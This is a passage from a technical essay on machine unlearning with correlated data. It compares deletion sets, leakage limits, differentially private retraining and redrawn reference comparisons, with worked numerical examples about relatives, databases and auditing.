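Ye, Cho and El Rouayheb tested their rule on simulated genomes, each a mosaic of 100 reference sequences with 100 positions. Hiding the first position with a fixed window required blanking about 30% of the sequence before leakage came close to zero. Their rule blanked about 12% and leaked nothing under the assumed model. They had not yet tested it on real genomes. The amount of computation doubles with each additional hidden position, although they expect fewer than ten hidden positions in any one region.

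When the data do not form a chain, the order in which the operator goes through the positions can greatly affect how many records it must withhold. Suppose Ann shares a separate yes-or-no question with each of Bob, Carl and Dina, everyone answers at random, and three deleted records state whether each pair's answers matched. If the operator considers Ann first, it releases her answers and must then withhold the other three people's, but if it considers her last, it withholds only hers. Ye and colleagues prove that finding the best order is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large case.

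Each of the three relatives' traits depends directly on the deleted person's, so the relatives do not form a chain either. Each trait matches the deleted person's with probability 0.9, so a local rule must withhold all three records unless the limit is at least 2.2. The rule that uses the deleted record releases each relative's record with probability 0.2, so it withholds 2.4 of the three on average. Ye and colleagues prove a bound which implies that no redaction rule with zero leakage can withhold fewer on average. Because the family has no records further removed from the deleted person that could be released, hiding that person means withholding most of the family's data.

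### When the blanks are informative

In databases, too, the choice of which entries to blank can reveal something about the deleted one. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, give the example of an employee who wants a salary band deleted. The band can be inferred from the employee's team and job title together, or from their level alone, so the database has to blank some of those entries too. But suppose team and title predict the band only for higher salaries. If the database blanks them only when they are predictive, anyone who sees the blanks can guess that the salary was high.

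They find that existing deletion systems control what can be inferred from the remaining data but not from the pattern of deletions. Massny and colleagues use a leakage measure that covers both, because Y includes the blanks.

The two lines of work can also differ in what they allow the remaining data to reveal. In *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025) aim to ensure that an observer can infer no more than was possible before the deleted value entered the database. If the relatives' records were already there, they may still reveal the deleted person's trait under this definition. A limit on leakage, by contrast, applies to the relatives' records regardless of when they were added.

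### If the assumed chain is wrong

All these calculations require knowing how the records depend on each other. If neighbouring nights in the phone data differ with probability 0.05 instead of the assumed 0.1, a fixed window of six records meant to limit leakage to 0.5 has a leakage of 1.04. An observer who starts at even odds can then become 74% sure instead of 62%. With the same error, the rule that was supposed to leak nothing has a leakage of 0.75, and the observer can become 68% sure.

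Ye, Cho and El Rouayheb prove a general bound for such errors. The mutual information between the hidden values and the publication is at most the *relative entropy* between the true and assumed distributions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For whole sequences, relative entropy grows with length. In the phone example, after 42 further records it exceeds one bit, the most anyone can learn about a yes-or-no record. The actual mutual information is only about 0.09 bits, so the bound can be far too high for long sequences.

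Massny and colleagues' exact result also covers only yes-or-no data. For records with more possible values, they propose protecting yes-or-no features of the data and leave the full problem for later work.

### From published data to trained models

These rules select which records to release before any training takes place. By the post-processing property, a model trained only on the released records cannot leak more about the deleted record than those records do. A model already trained on all the records must unlearn the withheld records as well as the deleted one. If the redaction limits leakage to 0.5 and the unlearning certificate has ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the two-sided bound limits the unlearned model's leakage to 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. This bound requires that the choice of records to withhold does not depend on the randomness in training, and it does not cover models published earlier.

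Redaction may withhold more records than necessary when the observer sees only a trained model, because it is designed for an observer who sees every remaining record exactly. A trained model can reveal much less about its training records, as in the hidden-city experiment with GPT-3.5. An operator could therefore keep more records, but would need a proven limit on what the model reveals about them, such as the one differential privacy provides.

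## What must an unlearning definition for correlated data specify?

An unlearning definition for correlated data must specify which inferences about the deleted person count as leakage, which correlations the observer may know about, and which releases the observer sees. It must also cover later deletions, specify who estimates the correlations, and allow an outside check. The usual certificate leaves most of this unspecified because it has a narrower aim. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes that aim as removing only the additional knowledge that came from training on the deleted records, and proposes calling this "untraining".

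Four changes to the certificate would address what the retained records imply about the deleted one. The operator could delete the related records too, limit leakage directly, train with differential privacy (DP) on the retained data, or compare the model with one trained on retained records that do not depend on the deleted one. In the example of three relatives who each match the deleted person with probability 0.9, each change can keep an observer who starts at even odds less than 60% confident about the deleted person's trait. If retraining reveals the relatives' traits, the plain certificate at ε = 0.5 guarantees that the observer can become at least 99.6% confident. The changes differ in whose data they give up and in how much the operator has to know.

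### Deleting the related records too

Let C(U) be the deletion set U together with every record that depends on it. The operator deletes all of C(U), and the certificate becomes

Pr[Ā(C(U), A(S), T(S)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(∅, A(S∖C(U)), T(S∖C(U))) ∈ W] + δ,

with the same inequality for the probabilities exchanged. Nothing that remains depends on the secret, so with δ = 0 the two-sided bound limits the leakage to 2ε. At ε = 0.1, the observer's belief rises from 50% to at most 55%. The operator has to choose C(U) from public facts, such as who is related to whom, because a choice based on the records' contents could reveal the secret.

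This version for trained models is an original construction. Chakraborty and colleagues published a similar rule for databases in 2025, which works on single cells of a table instead of whole records. Let dep(c | D) be the set of known dependencies that link a cell c to other filled cells in a database D. After erasing c, the operator must go on erasing cells until

dep(c | D after erasure) ⊆ dep(c | D when c was inserted),

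where the left side counts dependencies as if c still held its value. Suppose a table lists Alice's area code, 949, and someone later adds her city, Irvine, which has the codes 714 and 949. If she deletes the area code, the city still narrows it down to two, so the city has to go as well. If the city was there first, it can stay.

The order of joining matters just as much for the relatives. The operator must erase the traits of relatives who joined the database after the deleted person, but not the rest of their records. It can keep the traits of those who joined before. If two relatives joined before and one after, the two remaining traits can still shift the odds by a factor of 81.

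Chakraborty and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of extra cells to erase is NP-hard, but report that few extra deletions were needed on average across five datasets. Their method takes the list of dependencies as given and treats each one as either present or absent, regardless of its strength.

In a large family the deletion set can grow very quickly. Suppose each of the three relatives has two further close relatives in the data, each of those has two more, and so on, and every adjacent pair matches on the trait with probability 0.9. Deleting everyone within six steps of the person who requested deletion removes 189 other people's records. An observer who sees the 192 records at the seventh step could still guess the deleted trait correctly at least 79% of the time. If all 192 people have the trait, the odds that the deleted person has it shift by a factor of 488.

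A rule that removes only strongly related records would miss this. Each of the 192 records at the seventh step can shift the odds by a factor of only about 1.5, but the number of relatives doubles with every step, which outweighs the weakening of each link. If adjacent relatives matched with probability 0.75 instead, the links would weaken faster, and the same deletions would limit the observer to at most 57%. (These figures are original calculations.) In both cases, the operator would have to delete the whole connected family to remove all dependence.

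### Limiting the leakage directly

An operator could instead promise a limit ν on what an observer can infer. Let O₁, …, O_k be all the releases after the deletion. For every prior θ in a stated class Θ and every set W of possible series of releases,

Pr[(O₁, …, O_k) ∈ W | s true, θ] ≤ e^ν · Pr[(O₁, …, O_k) ∈ W | s false, θ],

and the same with "true" and "false" exchanged. At ν = 0.5, the observer's belief can rise from 50% to at most 62%, whether the evidence comes from the deleted record or from the relatives.

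This is the Pufferfish inequality applied to releases after a deletion. Massny and colleagues use the same measure of leakage for redacted data. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting how much an observer's belief about a deleted cell can change once they see the remaining data and the pattern of deletions. It counts learned models among the things that can leak, but it sets out a research agenda rather than a finished definition. As of early December 2026, no published definition appears to apply a Pufferfish-style limit to the unlearning of trained models, so the inequality above is original in that setting.

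The limit conflicts with a tight certificate whenever retraining leaks. If the retraining reference has leakage λ*, a certified model must leak at least λ* − 2ε, so the operator can keep both promises only if

ε ≥ (λ* − ν)/2.

For a reference that reveals all three relatives' traits, λ* is ln 729, and a limit of ν = 0.5 requires an ε of at least 3.0. If an observer can extract each trait with only 80% accuracy, ε must be at least 1.3.

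Allowing a larger δ does not resolve the conflict. Suppose retraining gives a model that reveals the exact number of relatives with the trait. That number separates the two values of the secret with an advantage of 94 percentage points, while a model with ν = 0.5 can separate them by at most 24. For at least one value of the secret, some test must therefore distinguish this model from a retrained one with an advantage of about 35 points. A certificate with ε = 0 would need a δ of about 0.35, which is too large to give meaningful protection. No model could then meet a regulator's demand for both a small leakage limit and close agreement with retraining.

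### Training privately on the retained data

The conflict disappears if retraining itself leaks little. The operator can keep the certificate and add a second requirement on the retraining reference O*. For any two retained datasets R and R′ that differ in one record,

Pr[O*(R) ∈ W] ≤ e^(ε_dp) · Pr[O*(R′) ∈ W].

Take ε_dp = 0.1 and consider one relative. Let p₁ be the probability that the model lands in W if the relative has the trait, and p₀ the probability if not. DP requires p₁ ≤ e^0.1 · p₀. If the deleted person had the trait, the overall probability of W is 0.9p₁ + 0.1p₀, and otherwise it is 0.1p₁ + 0.9p₀. The ratio is largest when p₁ = e^0.1 · p₀, so this relative contributes at most

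ln[(0.9e^0.1 + 0.1) / (0.1e^0.1 + 0.9)] ≈ 0.080

to the leakage. The relatives' traits are independent of one another once the deleted person's trait is known, so one can apply the argument to each in turn. Together they contribute 0.24, which raises the observer's belief from 50% to at most 56%.

Group privacy gives 57.4%. The two figures are close because a match probability of 0.9 is close to 1. If each relative matched with probability 0.6, the limit would fall to 51.5%, but group privacy would still give 57.4%.

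The 56% limit applies to exact retraining with DP. An approximate method adds up to 2ε to the leakage, so a certificate with ε = 0.1 raises the limit to 61%. If the operator instead trains once with DP at 0.1 and ignores the deletion request, the limit is 58%, because the deleted record adds at most 0.1 to the relatives' 0.24. The certificate gives a better bound than this only if its ε is below 0.05.

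More relatives also weaken the protection. The table gives the highest possible belief at ε_dp = 0.1 for the large family described earlier, with only the deleted person's record removed. These are original calculations based on Ghosh and Kleinberg's exact result for yes-or-no records.

| Family extends to | Relatives in the data | Highest belief | Highest belief by group privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
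| 1 step | 3 | 56% | 57% |
| 2 steps | 9 | 65% | 71% |
| 3 steps | 21 | 77% | 89% |
| 4 steps | 45 | 90% | 99% |

An operator who promises 56% must therefore either know roughly how many close relatives a person can have in the data or choose a much smaller ε_dp.

Two published definitions come close to this combination. Chourasia and Shah require DP for the remaining records as well as their own deletion guarantee. They meet both requirements with noisy gradient descent, where the noise that protects the remaining records also erases the deleted ones. Kaplan and colleagues combine DP over a whole series of releases with consistency after deletions. Their methods for linear statistics, histograms and clustering have error at most a constant factor larger than for privacy alone. Neither definition includes a prior or a secret, so translating their parameters into beliefs about the deleted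 person requires a calculation like the one above.

Noisy fine-tuning and the method of Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues do not qualify, because both end with ordinary training on the retained records. The noise savings that Heinzler and colleagues found are also unavailable here.

The loss of accuracy can be large. In Benarroch and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, the better of the two DP classifiers, at ε = 0.5, reached 79.6% accuracy only by keeping at most 34 records per writer, which discarded 70% of the data. The other kept all the data, added enough noise to cover a writer with 134 records, and reached 76.6%. An ε of 0.1 for each person would require about five times as much noise.

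### Redrawing the retained data

The remaining option changes the reference instead. Let R̃ be a fresh draw of the retained data from the prior θ, made without regard to the deleted record's value. For every value v of the deleted record, every θ in Θ and every W, the unlearned model O must satisfy

e^(−ε) · Pr[A(R̃) ∈ W | θ] ≤ Pr[O ∈ W | v, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R̃) ∈ W | θ].

The reference is the same for every v, so the leakage is at most 2ε. At ε = 0.1, the observer's belief can again reach 55%. This construction is also original, although it has the same general form as coupled-worlds privacy.

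Benarroch and colleagues say that the distribution of any reference should stay the same when the deleted content is replaced with arbitrary values. They prove that their own reference meets this condition, but the proof holds the retained records fixed. Chourasia and Shah's reference can also use the other people's original records. In a family, those records would probably have changed if the deleted person's trait had been different. Redrawing them when the trait is replaced extends the condition to correlated data.

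The operator has to redraw the three relatives together. All three have the trait in 36.5% of joint draws but in only 12.5% of separate draws, so if the operator drew them separately, a model could fail the test merely for showing that relatives resemble one another.

Retraining on the real relatives' data fails the definition if the model reveals their traits. If the deleted person lacks the trait, the probability of three positive relatives is 0.001, compared with 0.365 in the redrawn world. A model that outputs the exact number of positive relatives therefore satisfies the definition only if ε is at least ln 365, or about 5.9. If training is differentially private with ε_dp = 0.1, exact retraining satisfies the definition at ε = 0.13.

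For exact retraining, this definition is much the same as the leakage limit. The redrawn world is an average over the possible values of the secret, so a procedure with leakage ν is always within ν of it. But the definition suggests a different remedy, in which an operator could replace the relatives' records with invented ones drawn from the prior and retrain. This would satisfy the inequality with ε = 0 and keep the right mix of families in the training data. However, the three relatives would lose their real records, as they would under deletion, and the model might make false statements about them.

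### Which inferences count

A definition that forbids every inference about the deleted person also forbids learning about the population. Suppose an observer thinks that either 5% or 15% of smokers get a certain illness, with equal probability. A study that establishes the rate as 5% lowers the odds that a particular smoker will get the illness by a factor of 2.1, which is a leakage of 0.75. If leakage is limited to ν = 0.5, a release could identify the correct rate at most 92% of the time, even if a million people took part. With a limit of 0.1, it could do so at most 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

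The redrawn comparison has the same problem. If the rate is unknown, each smoker's record is evidence about the rate, and therefore about every other smoker. A fresh draw that ignores the deleted record would have to redraw the rate too.

The operator can avoid this by listing the facts that anyone may learn. Call them φ, and hold them fixed on both sides:

Pr[O ∈ W | s true, φ, θ] ≤ e^ν · Pr[O ∈ W | s false, φ, θ].

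If φ includes the rate of illness among smokers, the study's result no longer counts as leakage. The relatives' resemblance to the deleted person still counts, unless φ also includes the relatives' traits. In that case, even the exact count passes with ν = 0. A fact such as "this family carries the gene" falls between a population rate and an individual's traits, because it is general to a family but may describe only four people. The inequality doesn't determine whether φ should include such a fact, so someone has to decide and state the choice.

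Training with DP needs no explicit list, because whether it hides a fact depends on how many records support that fact. The drawback is that nobody has chosen how many records make a fact visible. At ε_dp = 0.1, a fact shared by a village of 500 people would probably remain visible, even if the villagers considered it private.

### The remaining choices

The table shows how each definition would settle the other questions. "After" and "before" refer to the deletion.

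| | Larger deletion set | Leakage limit | DP on the retained data | Redrawn comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Anything in the deleted record | Listed statements | Anything in the deleted record | Anything in the deleted record |
| Priors | Those in which the remaining records are unrelated to the deleted one | A stated class | Those with limited correlation, for a bound on belief | A stated class that the operator can sample from |
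| Releases seen | After | After, unless the limit also covers earlier ones | Before and after, if every model is private | After |
| Many requests | The deletion sets accumulate | Needs one limit for the whole series | ε_dp adds up for each record | Needs one comparison for the whole series |
| Who estimates the correlations | The operator, before deleting | The operator, before releasing | Anyone, even afterwards | The operator, in full detail |
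| Audit | Check the list of deletions and the certificate | Train on many simulated datasets | Change retained records and compare the models | Train on many simulated datasets |
| Closest published form | A rule for databases | Limits for statistics and redacted data | Definitions without a prior | Coupled-worlds privacy |

**What the observer sees.** Chourasia and Shah exclude attacks that compare models from before and after a deletion, because the right to be forgotten does not cover information published before the request. Benarroch and colleagues assume that the operator withdraws the old model and that nobody can use it afterward. This assumption may be realistic for a model behind a website, but not for one that people have downloaded. Suppose the operator published one model before the deletion and one after, both with DP at 0.1 for each record. An observer with both models can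 reach 64% instead of 56%, because the relatives' records affect both models and the deleted record affects the first.

The observer may also learn from the deletion process. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that maintenance work, such as rebuilding an index, can reveal that a deletion took place and when. They suggest hiding deletions by processing them in batches or adding decoy activity.

A definition must specify what happens after the deletion, because a guarantee that holds on that day can fail later. Chakraborty and colleagues note in their 2026 agenda that new data can strengthen a dependency that used to be weak. If a fourth relative joins the database, four positive traits can shift the odds about the deleted person by a factor of 6,561 instead of 729. With DP at 0.1, the limit rises only from 56% to 58%.

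To respond to such a change, an operator using one of the other three definitions has to recognise the newcomer as a relative of the deleted person, which requires keeping a note of who the deleted person was and who their relatives are. That note is personal data, and the deleted person may reasonably have expected the operator to delete it. An operator using DP on the retained data doesn't need such a note, because DP protects every record in the same way.

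A definition must specify **who estimates the correlations**. The operator usually has the most data, but also has a reason to underestimate them, because weaker correlations allow more accurate releases. DP lets someone else make the estimate after the release. Bai and colleagues note that their conversion can be applied to data already released under DP, so an outside expert could later work out how much protection a particular family had. An upper bound on the correlations is enough, and for network data they suggest finding one by setting aside the records nearest to the secret.

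For databases, Chakraborty and colleagues propose reporting the leakage through the declared dependencies separately from the *slack*, the leakage through dependencies that the operator has missed:

total leakage ≤ leakage through declared rules + slack.

This works only if the slack includes inferences that combine missed rules with declared ones. Suppose an employee's manager indicates the employee's level, and the level indicates the salary. The operator has erased the salary and the level, but declared only the first rule. Neither rule alone reveals anything about the salary, because the declared rule only gives the level and the missed rule needs the level, which is blank. Together, they allow someone to infer the salary from the manager. An estimate based on the missed rules alone would therefore put the total leakage at zero.

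The definition must specify **how to audit it**. An auditor can test DP on the retained data without a prior, by changing one retained record, training again many times and checking whether the models differ too much. Testing the leakage limit or the redrawn comparison is harder, since the auditor must also redraw the relatives' records each time, and the result holds only for the prior used. In both cases, training more models gives a more precise result. If an attack guesses the secret correctly in 56% of 1,000 trained models, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Benarroch and colleagues used 2,048 training and deletion runs per setting for their membership test, with a simple classifier and only 200 writers. That many runs would take too much compute for a large language model.

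A check that takes less computation can at least flag risky deletion requests. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the term *retained support* for what persists after a deletion because similar records remain. It relates this to *leverage*, which measures how strongly a record's own value affects the model's prediction for it. Suppose a record in a least-squares regression with a penalty on large parameters has a leverage of 0.01, and the model's prediction misses its value by 2 units. Deleting the record and retraining then changes the prediction by about 0.02 units. If the prediction is accurate enough to be sensitive, deletion will not help, and the operator can learn this before promising anything. However, low leverage does not show which other records are responsible, and it can result from a harmless population trend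 as easily as from a sibling's file.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose that the operator issue a machine-checkable *attestation*. It would record when the system physically erased the data and give a limit on leakage for named sets of dependencies and releases. An auditor could verify the calculation but would still need separate evidence that the named dependencies match the real ones.
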